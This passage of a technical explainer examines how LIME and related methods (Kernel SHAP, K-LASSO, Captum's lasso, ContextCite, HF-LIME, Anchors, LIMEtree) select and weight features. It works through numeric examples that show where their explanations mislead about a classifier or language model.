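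This kernel has little to do with closeness to the original. With 50 features, the samples with exactly one feature present have the same total weight as those with exactly one missing, and about 13 times the total weight of those with 25 present. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives almost no weight to nearly empty samples. Lundberg and Lee chose their kernel to produce Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders in which the features could be added. Across these orders, the number of other features already present when a given feature is added is equally likely to be anything from zero to d − 1.

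In the three-word example, "not" comes before "good" in half of all orders, so the Shapley value of "good" is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.2) = +0.10. "Not" gets −0.40 and "film" gets 0. These are the same weights as for LIME without a kernel, because the only interaction involves two words. But the intercept is now 0.5, the score of the empty text, and 0.5 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.2, the score of the full text. With LIME's intercept of 0.65, the sum was 0.35.

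The two methods give different weights when more features interact. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a shape detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape is fully visible, its pixels are spread over m superpixels, and the replacement value is black. The detector then outputs 1 only if all m superpixels are present. Without a kernel, each of them gets a weight of 1/2^(m−1), because that is the chance that the other m − 1 are present. Each one's Shapley value is 1/m, an equal share of the output.

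| Superpixels containing the shape | LIME weight of each, no kernel | Shapley value of each | Fall in output if one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1 |

With five superpixels, LIME's surrogate predicts an output of 0.19 for the intact picture, although the detector outputs 1. The weights are small because a random sample rarely contains all five pieces. A finer segmentation would make them even smaller for the same detector and picture. Comparing the size of weights between two images, or between two segmentations of the same image, is therefore unsafe.

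Shapley values have the advantage that they always add up to the difference between the outputs for the intact and empty inputs, but they don't measure removal effects either. Removing any one of the five superpixels lowers the output by 1, not by its Shapley value of 0.20, and "good" has a Shapley value of +0.10 in a text whose score doubles when "good" is deleted. Deleting a word and running the classifier again measures the removal effect directly, but it misses features that duplicate each other, such as "free" and "prize" in the spam filter. A large gap between a weight and the effect of a single deletion usually means that the feature's effect depends on what else is present, so the two are still worth comparing.

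## How is the short list of features chosen?

A reader can't do much with 400 weights for a 400-word review, so LIME limits an explanation to K features and must choose which ones to keep. Comparing candidate lists requires no new calls to the classifier, because every list uses the same perturbed samples and recorded outputs. But each list requires its own regression, which is feasible for the 19,600 possible sets of three from 50 superpixels, but not for sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues call solving this problem exactly intractable, so they approximate the solution with the lasso.

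### The lasso and its path

The lasso fits all the features at once but adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Leaving the kernel aside for a moment, it minimizes

(1/2n) Σ (f(z) − g(z′))² + α Σ |wⱼ|,

where n is the number of samples and α sets the strength of the penalty. The intercept carries no penalty. This is how scikit-learn, the Python library that lime uses for its regressions, defines the problem in the code for its lasso path, of which GitVerse hosts a copy. Other programs may scale the loss differently, which changes the values of α but not the order in which features appear.

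The lasso penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. Moving a weight away from zero reduces the loss at a rate equal to the absolute covariance between the feature and the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain, but increases the penalty at the rate α. If the covariance is smaller than α, the penalty grows faster than the loss falls, so the weight stays at zero. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the weights instead. The square of a tiny weight is negligible, so ridge regression shrinks weights but almost never removes a feature.

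With a large α, every weight is zero. As α falls, features enter one at a time, starting with the one whose covariance with the output is largest. The lasso path is the record of all the weights at every value of α. Between one entry and the next, the weights change in straight lines, so a program only has to calculate the points where a feature enters or leaves. Least-angle regression does this by moving the weights of the active features so that their covariances with the unexplained output shrink together, until another feature's covariance equals theirs and that feature becomes active too. Computing the whole path takes about as much computation as a few ordinary regressions.

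The text "not good film" shows the path on a small scale. With all eight subsets counted equally, its least-squares weights were −0.40 for "not", +0.10 for "good" and 0 for "film". Each word's variance is ¼, so its covariance with the output is a quarter of its weight. "Not" therefore enters at a penalty of 0.10 and "good" at 0.025, while "film" never enters. After a word has entered, its weight is 4α closer to zero than the least-squares weight:

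| Penalty α | "not" | "good" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.025 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.36 | +0.06 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |

### K-LASSO, step by step

The 2016 paper describes K-LASSO in one sentence: select K features with the lasso path, then learn their weights by least squares. The LIME source code, which offers the lasso path as an option, shows how the selection works in detail:

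1. Subtract the kernel-weighted average from each column of the 0/1 vectors and from the recorded outputs. This takes care of the intercept.
2. Multiply each sample's row and its output by the square root of its kernel weight. When the regression squares the errors, each error then counts in proportion to the kernel weight.
3. Compute the lasso path.
4. Start at the end of the path, where the penalty is smallest, and go back until at most K weights differ from zero. These are the selected features.

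Searching backward from the end of the path usually selects the first K features to enter it. The search can select a different set when features are correlated, because a feature's weight can return to zero further along the path. A final regression on the selected features then gives the weights that the user sees.

For K = 1 in the example, the procedure stops at α = 0.025, just before "good" enters, and selects "not". The refit changes the weight of "not" from −0.30 to −0.40. Without the refit, this weight would depend on "good", which isn't in the explanation, because the penalty at this point is a quarter of the weight of "good" and shrinks the weight of "not" by exactly 0.10. When features are uncorrelated, the lasso shrinks every selected weight in magnitude by the weight of the strongest feature left out, for any K. Without the refit, even a decisive word would therefore look unimportant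 if the strongest omitted word had nearly the same weight.

The refitted surrogate has an R² of 0.62, and adding "good" raises it only to 0.65. A user seeing this might choose K = 1 and get an explanation that omits "good", even though deleting "good" from the full text doubles the score. If the positive and negative effects of "good" in different samples had cancelled exactly, it would never have entered the path.

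### When the shortcuts give the exact answer

The lime library has two other ways to select features. Forward selection adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that raises R² most. The other option fits a regression with all the features and keeps the K features whose weights are largest in absolute value.

If the features are independent and each is present in half of the samples, forward selection and sorting by weight choose the same features as the lasso. The lasso adds features in order of covariance, which is a quarter of the weight. Forward selection also follows the order of the weights, because adding feature j raises the explained variance by wⱼ²/4 whichever features are already in the model. All three methods find the best set of K features, because the variance that a set explains is the sum of these separate contributions.

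In image explanations, the features are nearly uncorrelated. When each of 50 superpixels is kept or removed with equal probability, the correlation between any two is only about −0.001 under the default kernel. The three methods then produce the same list, apart from chance errors.

### How correlated words change the list

The features are correlated in long texts because the library chooses the number of words to remove uniformly at random. Some samples keep nearly every word and others keep almost none, so if one word is present, any other is more likely to be present too. The correlation between two words is about 0.33, which the default kernel lowers to about 0.20.

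Suppose a long film review contains six words that affect the classifier, each by a fixed amount, and many words that don't. The table shows each word's effect and its place in the selection order, assuming a correlation of 0.20 and enough samples that chance errors are negligible.

| Word | Effect | Largest weights | Forward selection | Lasso path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overlong | −0.10 | 1st | 3rd | 5th |
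| superb | +0.08 | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| moving | +0.07 | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |
| funny | +0.06 | 4th | 4th | 3rd |
| clever | +0.05 | 5th | 5th | 4th |
| warm | +0.04 | 6th | 6th | 6th |

"Overlong" has the largest effect, but samples that contain it also tend to contain the five words of praise, so the average output is only 0.04 lower with "overlong" than without it. The same mechanism raises the difference for "superb" from 0.08 to 0.104. Forward selection fully refits the weights of "superb" and "moving" before selecting the next word, which accounts for enough of the praise that it no longer masks the effect of "overlong". The lasso keeps the weights of the words it has selected close to zero, so more of the praise remains unexplained and masks "overlong" for longer.

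With K = 4, K-LASSO, the published procedure, would omit the most influential word in the review. Its list has an R² of 0.69, compared with 0.87 for each of the other two methods. The example is built to show this problem, and K-LASSO would have less trouble with a review whose influential words all pushed the prediction in the same direction.

With K = 1, the right method is less obvious. "Superb" gives an R² of 0.35 and "overlong" only 0.05, so "superb" better predicts the classifier's output on perturbed samples, but "overlong" is the better choice for a reader who wants to know which word matters most. However, the refit would then give "overlong" a weight of −0.04, because a one-word surrogate can't separate that word's effect from the effect of the missing praise. Selecting by largest weights and then refitting can therefore report a different weight from the one used to select the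 word.

A kernel can also create negative correlations, as it does in very short texts. With three words, all eight subsets equally frequent and the default kernel, the correlation between any two words is −0.17. If the words add 0.30, 0.20 and −0.28 to the score, the first word has the largest weight. However, the difference in average output with and without the word is +0.31 for the first word and −0.36 for the third, so the lasso and forward selection both choose the third.

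### Few samples

Chance errors affect the methods differently. Choosing by largest weights requires a reliable estimate of every weight at once, while the lasso and forward selection begin by comparing features one at a time. For example, with 50 superpixels, coin-flip samples and no kernel, the surrogate's typical error might be 0.10 when it uses all the superpixels and 0.15 when it uses only one. With 60 samples, the formula for the standard error of a weight then gives 0.063 for the full regression and 0.039 for a single superpixel. With 1,000 samples, the full regression has the smaller standard error, at 0.006 compared with 0.009.

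These errors matter more when selecting features than when estimating a single weight, because the irrelevant region most likely to be selected is the one with the largest error. Among 49 irrelevant regions, the largest chance error is typically about two and a half times the standard error. In the full regression with 60 samples, the largest error is about 0.16, so an irrelevant region could easily displace one with a real effect of 0.10. Some variants of LIME test along the path whether there are enough samples to decide which feature comes next.

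With fewer samples than features, least squares has no unique solution, so the largest weights mean little. The lasso can still work if only a few features matter.

### Two words that do the same job

More samples don't help when two features are equally good. For example, a classifier might give the review "a superb, excellent film" a score of 0.9 if at least one of the two adjectives is present and 0.3 if neither is. Under fair coin flips, each adjective has a weight of 0.30 and would enter the lasso path at a penalty of 0.075, but with K = 1, one of them must be dropped.

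Random sampling usually decides which adjective is chosen, as with "free" and "prize" in the spam filter. If the scores are exactly equal, the code for forward selection keeps the first candidate it tried, which is the word that comes first in the text. In both cases the explanation names one adjective with a weight of 0.30 and doesn't indicate that the other would have done as well. A reader who deletes the named adjective to check the explanation will see no change in the classifier's output, because the other adjective is still there.

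Setting K = 2 solves the problem in this review. So does treating the two adjectives as a single feature that each sample either keeps or removes. This feature gets a weight of 0.60 and fits perfectly, but someone first has to suspect that the adjectives are connected. A simpler precaution is to check the weight of the best feature left out. With 1,000 samples, the difference between the two adjectives' weights has a standard error of about 0.013, so a gap smaller than about 0.03 doesn't justify listing one and omitting the other.

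Larger groups of synonyms can drop out of the list entirely. Each additional synonym halves the weights, as each additional superpixel did for the shape detector, so with five synonyms each gets 0.0375. An unrelated word with a weight of 0.05 would then rank above all five, even though removing them together would lower the probability by 0.6.

### What the software does by default

The paper presents K-LASSO as the method, but the lime library uses it only if the user selects it. By default, according to the LIME documentation, the library uses forward selection to choose up to six features, and picks the features with the largest weights when more than six are requested. The documentation also says that forward selection takes a lot of computation when many features are chosen. Choosing six words out of 400 this way takes 2,385 small regressions, while picking the largest weights takes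 one. Because the method changes after six features, a list of seven may not contain all six features from the shorter list for the same prediction.

The library also departs from the paper in the last step, where it refits the selected features by ridge regression instead of least squares. Scikit-learn's ridge regression doesn't divide the loss by the number of samples, so its penalty has more effect when there are fewer samples. With the default kernel, it shrinks the coefficients by about 1% with 1,000 samples and roughly 14% with 50. When features are uncorrelated, ridge regression shrinks their coefficients by the same proportion, unlike the lasso, so their order doesn't change.

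For images, the documentation gives a default limit of 100,000 features, far more than the number of regions in any ordinary segmentation, so the explanation contains every region. Only the display selects among them, showing the five with the largest positive weights. These weights come from a regression on all the regions and aren't refitted after the selection, so a region's weight doesn't depend on how many others are shown. By contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues set K = 10 for images in their 2016 paper.

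The R port of the library follows the same automatic rule. In its manual, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty also list an option that selects features with a decision tree and requires K to be a power of two. For images, the port by default outlines every supporting region with a weight of at least 0.02. The number of regions shown therefore varies with the picture, but it also depends on the segmentation, because cutting an object into more pieces can push each piece's weight below 0.02.

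The version of LIME in Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, has no K. By default, it fits a lasso with a penalty of 0.01 and reports the weights without a refit. If all subsets counted equally, "not good film" would get weights of −0.36 and +0.06, as in the table of the lasso path. Captum's kernel is wide enough that it changes these weights only moderately. The penalty shrinks every weight by about 0.04 and removes any feature whose weight would otherwise be smaller than that, including all five synonyms in the previous example.

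Captum's code draws only 25 samples by default, although its description of the setting lists 50. If the surrogate's typical error is 0.1, a weight then has a standard error of about 0.04, the same as the cut-off. An irrelevant feature, considered on its own, would have about a one-in-three chance of passing the cut-off, so the number of samples is the more urgent setting to change.

An older edition of Captum's documentation page *LIME* gives the default penalty as 1.0. That penalty would remove every feature if the classifier returns probabilities. The covariance between a 0/1 feature and a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so no feature can be selected at a penalty above 0.25. A penalty of 1.0 could only produce an explanation for outputs on a larger scale, such as a network's raw class scores.

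| Procedure | Length of the list | How it selects | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-LASSO (2016 paper) | K | Lasso path | Least squares |
| lime, text | K | Forward selection up to 6, largest weights above | Ridge, penalty 1 |
| lime, images | All regions; display shows up to 5 | By weight, in the display only | Ridge, penalty 1 |
| Captum | Whatever the penalty leaves | Lasso, penalty 0.01 | Lasso, no refit |

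Kernel SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, has no selection step. Software that computes it may still offer a penalty or a limit on the number of features, and users who want Shapley values should check that both are off.

### Setting K or the penalty

Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of features, K, because hundreds of contributing features are hard to understand even if someone can inspect each weight. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, or vary between inputs, but they use a constant and leave other choices to future work. Defaults differ between tools without much explanation. For tabular data, lime lists 10 features, while the documentation page *LocalModel* gives 3 for a similar tool in the R package iml.

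One way to choose K is to increase it until another feature no longer improves the fit by more than chance would. With 1,000 samples and 49 irrelevant regions, the best-fitting irrelevant region removes roughly 0.6% of the remaining squared error by chance. In the three-word example, adding "good" removes 10% of the squared error that remains after "not" is included, so "good" belongs in the list even though R² rises by only a few points. This rule guards against including irrelevant features, but it doesn't help find features whose effects cancel on average, and it can stop too early when the effect of a large group of synonyms is split among many small weights.

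With a fixed penalty, the length of the list varies with the prediction. A prediction that depends on one word of a review gets a shorter explanation than one that depends on twelve. But the right penalty depends on the scale of the output. If a program expresses the same probabilities as percentages, every covariance is 100 times larger, and a penalty of 0.01 removes almost no features. Fixing the number of features, K, avoids this problem because K doesn't depend on the output's scale.

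The penalty can also come from the data. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* uses cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the surrogate to part of the samples and picks the penalty whose fits best predict the rest. It draws 2^N samples for a prompt of N sentences, up to a maximum of 1,000, so the cap applies to prompts of ten or more sentences. Cross-validation adjusts automatically to the output's scale, but it selects for good predictions rather than a short list. It often picks a small penalty that lets in some irrelevant features, because a few tiny extra weights harm predictions less than heavily shrinking the important ones.

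### Sentences in a language model's context

The lasso is also used to explain text that language models generate. A model may receive a long document as context for a question, and a user may want to know which sentences led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats the sentences as features. It deletes about half of them at random, computes how likely the model is to produce the same answer from what remains, and repeats this for a few dozen random subsets. It then fits a lasso, counting all samples equally, and uses each sentence's weight as its score.

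The surrogate predicts the logit of the probability p, ln(p/(1−p)), which can be any real number, while p is limited to between 0 and 1. Effects that interact on the probability scale can simply add on the logit scale. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.99, and removing either of two sentences divides its odds by ten. Removing one lowers the probability by 0.08, but removing both lowers it by 0.49, about three times the sum of the separate effects. On the logit scale, each removal subtracts 2.3 and both together subtract 4.6.

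In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the language model Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences. Their method fits a linear surrogate with one weight per sentence to only 32 samples, so infinitely many surrogates would fit perfectly. The lasso favours one with few non-zero weights. Two sentences are mainly responsible for the answer, and on unseen combinations of sentences the outputs fall into four clusters, one for each way of including or excluding those two.

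The lasso works only if answers depend on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by counting the sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the answer's probability. In both news summaries and question answering, the number relevant to a given statement was often small, even when the context was long. On combinations of sentences held out from the fit, the lasso was accurate with just a few samples, fewer than ordinary least squares needed. These tests support using the lasso for single statements, but a summary that draws a little from throughout the context would be harder.

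Later work has reused the method with small changes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies it to single tokens, with a penalty of 0.01, and gives the same reason why fewer samples than features should be enough. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies it to conversations with AI agents, with 64 samples and the same penalty. It stops the model from attending to passages instead of deleting them, which leaves every other token in its place. It criticizes the amount of computation required, because 64 samples take 64 passes through the conversation, compared with one for methods that use the model's attention scores.

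*TracLLM* (2025), which proposes a competing method, classifies ContextCite as LIME with a uniform kernel and reports that it performs below the best methods at tracing outputs to texts in long contexts. Repeated facts may be one reason. If two sentences state the same fact, the answer might have a probability of 0.9 when either or both are present and 0.01 when neither is. Each sentence then gets a weight of about 3.4 on the logit scale before any shrinkage, which correctly marks both as sources. If ten sentences state the fact, each gets a weight of only about 0.013. Unless the program rescales the data first, a penalty of 0.01 removes weights below 0.04, so all ten sentences would be dropped from the list.

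Removing one sentence at a time wouldn't find it either, since the other copies remain. *AttriBoT* (2024) looks for ways to approximate these single-removal effects with less compute, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to the model guarantee a good approximation of all of them at once. *AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as another approximation of the same quantity, but the two agree only when each sentence contributes independently of the others. For a document that repeats itself, grouping the sentences that state the same fact and removing each group together makes more sense.

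## How faithful are the explanations to the classifier?

An analyst can test whether an explanation is faithful by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's, by checking whether the explanation names features the classifier is known to use, or by removing features in order of weight and measuring how the classifier's output changes. These tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

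### What each measure misses

R² on the perturbed samples can be computed from the values already used to fit the regression. But it is an average over samples that lack many features, so it can be high even when the surrogate is badly wrong about the input itself.

Suppose a review contains ten words of praise, and the classifier's logit is the number of these words present minus 3. The full review has a logit of 7, which is a probability of 0.999, and deleting one word lowers this probability by only 0.0016. If each sample keeps each word with probability 1/2 and all samples are weighted equally, a linear surrogate fitted to the probabilities gives each word a weight of 0.117, about 75 times that effect. Its prediction for the full review is 1.39, which exceeds the maximum possible probability of 1. Yet its R² is 0.83, because about two thirds of the samples contain four to six of the ten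 words, and in that range each word makes a large difference.

Comparing the surrogate's and classifier's outputs for the intact input would expose this error. Kernel SHAP forces the two outputs to be equal, but LIME doesn't.

R² also depends on how much the classifier's output varies. A surrogate that is typically off by 0.02 has an R² of 0.99 if the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.20, but only 0.36 if it is 0.025. The root mean squared error (RMSE) avoids this because it gives the typical error in the same units as the output. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) note in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* that R² can also be negative, which means that the surrogate does worse than a constant guess. An unweighted least-squares fit with an intercept never has a negative R² on the samples used to fit it, so R² is more informative on fresh samples.

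Recall is the share of the features used by the classifier that appear in the explanation, so computing it requires knowing which features the classifier uses. Recall doesn't depend on the signs or sizes of the weights, so the explanation of the ten-word review would get a perfect score. Irrelevant features in the explanation don't lower it either. If a classifier uses four words and the explanation lists those four and six others, recall is still 100%.

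Insertion and deletion scores can be computed without knowing the correct explanation, but they depend only on how the explanation ranks the features. An explanation that weights two words 0.30 and 0.29 gets the same score as one that weights them 0.90 and 0.01. These scores also test very few combinations of features. Deleting 50 superpixels one after another produces 51 images, out of about 10¹⁵ possible ones.

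A more serious problem is that the test usually removes features the same way the explanation method did. Pham and colleagues showed in an experiment on film reviews that this can determine which method scores best.

### The recall test of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested recall on classifiers simple enough to inspect. They used two collections of 2,000 product reviews, one for books and one for DVDs, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. On each collection they trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree to label reviews as positive or negative, and made sure that neither used more than ten features for any review. LIME drew 15,000 samples per review and listed ten words. They compared it with three other methods:

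- Parzen, the approach of Baehrens and colleagues, imitates the classifier everywhere and picks the ten words with the largest gradients.
- Greedy removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changes or it has removed ten words.
- Random picks ten words by chance.

LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both collections. Greedy did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where changing one word at a time often has no effect. Parzen's recall was low overall, which Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of imitating a classifier with so many input features.

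The result is good, but the conditions favoured LIME. Both classifiers took a bag of words as input, so each interpretable feature corresponded to one of the classifier's own features. Deleting a word changed its feature to zero, which is the usual value because most words are absent from most reviews. The samples therefore resembled ordinary inputs for these classifiers, unlike a photograph with grey patches given to an image classifier or a broken sentence given to a transformer.

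LIME's list was also always long enough, and LIME had three times as many samples as the library draws by default. Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's settings by cross-validation, as they did for Parzen. The correct features presumably included only words that occurred in the review. A decision tree can also check that a word is absent, but LIME could not have named a word missing from the review.

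LIME found most of the words the decision trees used, which is more impressive than these conditions suggest because a tree combines words in ways that a linear surrogate can't reproduce. However, recall measures only how many of those words LIME found, and finding them is easier than describing how they work together.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A neural network has no short list of features to check an explanation against. The tests on malaria cells and question answering instead compare explanations with where a person would look, which may differ from what the network used.

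Researchers can avoid this problem by training a classifier to rely on a feature they have chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues did so with 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The resulting classifier, a logistic regression on features from the Inception network, classified an animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. They used it to study whether people would notice this flaw, not to score the explanations. A score would have covered only that one feature, because training a classifier to rely on it doesn't reveal what else the classifier responds to.

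Another of their experiments tested LIME's predictions on classifiers that they couldn't inspect so easily. One was a random forest of 1,000 trees that received only the average of a review's word embeddings, so its features were not words. The test worked like this:

1. Declare a random quarter of all words untrustworthy.
2. Remove these words from a review and run the classifier. If its prediction changes, the original prediction counts as untrustworthy.
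3. Remove the untrustworthy words from LIME's linear surrogate instead. If the surrogate's prediction changes, a simulated user distrusts the original prediction.
4. Compare the user's verdicts with the correct ones.

The score was F1, which is high only if the simulated user trusts most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the others. LIME had the highest F1 for all four types of classifier on both collections of reviews. Its lead over greedy and random means little, because those methods give no weights, so the simulated user distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained even one untrustworthy word. A list of ten random words contains at least one untrustworthy word about 94% of the time.

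Parzen is the fair comparison because its user followed the same rule as LIME's. On the random forest it scored 94.3 out of 100 for books and 94.2 for DVDs, so LIME can't have been more than six points ahead there. The experiment shows that a linear surrogate can predict how removing words affects a classifier that doesn't use words as features. But it tests only whether the predicted class changes when many words are removed together, which is close to what LIME's samples measure. A surrogate could pass this test and still be wrong about the effect of deleting a single word.

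### Features that act jointly

When fair coins decide which features stay and there is no kernel, one can calculate exactly how much a linear surrogate loses to joint effects. Code each feature as s = +1 if it is present and −1 if it is removed. Any classifier's output on the perturbed samples can then be written as

f = Σ F(S) · ∏ sⱼ.

The sum runs over all sets S of features, and the product runs over the features j in S. F(S) is called the Fourier coefficient of S. The variance of f is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. The best linear surrogate captures only the coefficients of single features, so its R² is the share of the variance that comes from single features.

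For "not good film", this gives

f = 0.5 − 0.20 s(not) + 0.05 s(good) − 0.15 s(not) s(good).

The single words contribute 0.0400 and 0.0025 to the variance, and the pair contributes 0.0225. The linear surrogate explains all of the variance except the pair's share, which is 35%.

The loss grows quickly with the number of features involved. If a classifier responds only when all of m features are present, as the shape detector did, the best linear surrogate has an R² of

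m / (2^m − 1).

This is 0.67 for two features, 0.43 for three, 0.16 for five and 0.01 for ten. The same formula holds for a classifier that responds when at least one of m features is present, such as a spam filter with a list of m trigger words.

A joint effect can also disappear from the explanation. Suppose a classifier gives a review 0.8 if it contains both "not" and "bad" or neither of them, and 0.2 if it contains only one. Both words then get a weight of zero, and R² is 0. Yet deleting either word from a review that says "not bad" lowers the score by 0.6. The low R² here is a sign that the explanation is missing something. If several other words had large separate effects, R² would be high and the missing joint effect would be easy to overlook.

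### A neighbourhood too wide for a linear fit

LIME relies on the fact that a curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, but its samples often cover too long a stretch. In the review with ten words of praise, the probability climbs steeply when about three of the ten words are present and hardly changes near the full text, so a single straight line can't describe both parts.

For words and superpixels, this problem overlaps with joint effects. A 0/1 feature has no values in between, so a linear surrogate can fail only because the effect of one feature depends on others. In the review, the effect of deleting one word depends on how many others remain. If the surrogate's target is the logit, as in ContextCite, every word in the review gets a weight of 1 and the fit is perfect, but readers have to think in log-odds. Logits don't help when features also interact on the log-odds scale.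 Narrowing the neighbourhood has a limit too, because the smallest possible change is removing one whole word.

Researchers have studied the width of the neighbourhood mainly on tabular data, because numbers in a table can change by any amount. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) cites Laugel and colleagues (2018) as showing that the width matters for local surrogates. Laugel and colleagues also proposed a variant that samples around the decision boundary, the points where the classifier switches between classes.

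This measures something different from sampling around the input. In the ten-word review, the boundary lies where only three words of praise remain, and one word there changes the probability by about 0.23. That figure helps show what would overturn the verdict, but deleting one word from the full review has an effect close to zero. An explanation should make clear which of the two effects it describes.

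Shrestha and colleagues measured the error for six kernel widths on five tabular datasets and three types of classifier. They compared LIME with LEMON, a 2023 method that keeps the linear surrogate but samples differently, and with their own method, HF-LIME. The table shows the RMSE for a small neural network on the Wine dataset, which has 13 features:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
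| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default for 13 features) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

LIME's error rises with the width in this example and in most others. One exception is a naive Bayes classifier on the liver dataset, where the error fell from 0.449 at a width of 0.3 to 0.023 at 4.0. That classifier probably gives nearly the same answer everywhere far from the data, which makes it easy to imitate on average.

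An error of 0.811 can't come from curvature alone. A constant prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, and a least-squares fit should do no worse than a constant on samples like those it was fitted to. The likely cause is that LIME was fitted to one set of samples and tested on another. LIME draws its samples from the whole feature space and gives distant ones less weight. The 50,000 test samples came from a ball around the input, and at large widths many of them probably lay far outside the region LIME had sampled.

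LEMON and HF-LIME also draw their training samples from such a ball. They pick a random direction, then draw a distance from a distribution determined by the kernel. This gives them an advantage similar to the one a method has when its deletion test uses its own replacement value. Better sampling also accounts for most of the improvement. LEMON, which still uses a linear surrogate, had an average error 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% below LIME's.

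The rest of HF-LIME's improvement comes from replacing the straight line with multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS. These are built from hinge functions, max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), which are zero on one side of a threshold t and rise in a straight line on the other. For example, a wine's alcohol content could have no effect below 13% and a growing effect above it. MARS chooses the thresholds from the data and can also multiply hinges of different features to represent joint effects. HF-LIME's error was 32% below LEMON's on average. Shrestha and colleagues write that it was the lowest everywhere, but their table contains a few exceptions, including the first row above.

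They also consider MARS about as easy to interpret as linear regression. That is true of a single hinge, but less so of several hinges and their products. For each feature, HF-LIME aggregates the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it into one number. If this means adding them, the result can mislead. For example, a straight line with a slope of 0.3 can consist of one hinge with a coefficient of +0.3 and its mirror image with a coefficient of −0.3, and these coefficients add up to zero.

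Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME only on tabular data and left images for later work. Most of the method would serve no purpose for 0/1 features, because random points in a ball don't correspond to texts with whole words removed, and a hinge on a 0/1 feature is either the feature itself or its opposite. Only the products of hinges would add anything to a linear surrogate.

### Rules and trees

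Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, explains a prediction with a rule instead of feature weights. An anchor is a set of features that, when kept in place, almost always keeps the predicted class the same, whatever happens to the other features. The rule's precision is the share of samples with those features in which the class stays the same, and the user sets a minimum for it, such as 95%. Its coverage is the share of all samples to which the rule applies.

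In "not good film", every sample that contains "not" scores below 0.5. The rule "if 'not' is present, the review is negative" therefore has a precision of 100%, and it applies to half of the samples when a fair coin decides whether to keep each word. For the shape detector, the rule would require all five superpixels to be present, which describes the detector far better than five weights of 0.06.

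Short rules are easy to read, but they don't show how much each feature affects the score. The anchor for "not good film" doesn't show that deleting "good" doubles the score, because the class stays negative. A spam comment with both "free" and "prize" has two equally good anchors, and a reader who sees one may not suspect the other. If a prediction depends on many small effects and is close to the decision boundary, only a long rule can guarantee it. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list complex outputs as the method's weak point, which makes sense because the method needs a definite class to guarantee.

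Sokol and Flach's method, LIMEtree, predicts the classifier's numerical output with a regression tree fitted to the 0/1 vectors. Each branching point tests whether one word or region is present, and each leaf gives the classifier's average output for the samples that reach it. For "not good film", a tree that splits on "not" and then on "good" has four leaves, with values 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and reproduces the classifier's output exactly.

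A single tree can cover several classes because each leaf can hold a probability for each of them. LIME fits a separate surrogate for every class, and Sokol and Flach point out that these surrogates can present competing or contradictory evidence. For example, linear surrogates for "husky" and "Eskimo dog" might predict probabilities for the same masked image that add up to more than 1, which can't happen in a tree whose leaves average the classifier's real outputs.

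Sokol and Flach tested this on photographs from ImageNet and other collections, using SLIC regions and black as the replacement value. They ran the classifier on every combination of regions instead of a random sample and put no limit on the number of regions in LIME's surrogates. For the top class on ImageNet, the average loss was:

| Surrogate | Loss |
|---|---|
| LIME, all regions | 0.0367 |
| Tree with 66% of the maximum depth | 0.0060 |
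| Complete tree | 0 |

The complete tree has zero loss because it has one leaf for every combination of regions, which makes it a table of recorded outputs. The middle row is better evidence, since that tree had to summarise the outputs and still had a sixth of LIME's loss. But that tree isn't small, because with nine regions, two thirds of the maximum depth is six levels, which allows up to 64 leaves, compared with nine weights for LIME. All three losses concern images with blacked-out regions, so even the complete tree reproduces any effect the blacking out has on the classifier's output.

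Trying every combination also limits the method to a few features, since twenty regions have about a million combinations. On tabular data, even a complete tree had some error, because each bin covers many values and the classifier may treat them differently.

In a pilot study, eight people compared LIMEtree with LIME. They answered 25% more questions about the classifier's behaviour correctly with LIMEtree, but all of them rated extracting the answers as difficult or very difficult with LIMEtree and easy or very easy with LIME. Sokol and Flach suspect that participants misread LIME's weights and were overconfident. They suggest that software could extract the answers from the tree automatically. That would help with specific questions, such as what happens if two regions disappear together, but the reader would still have to know what to ask.

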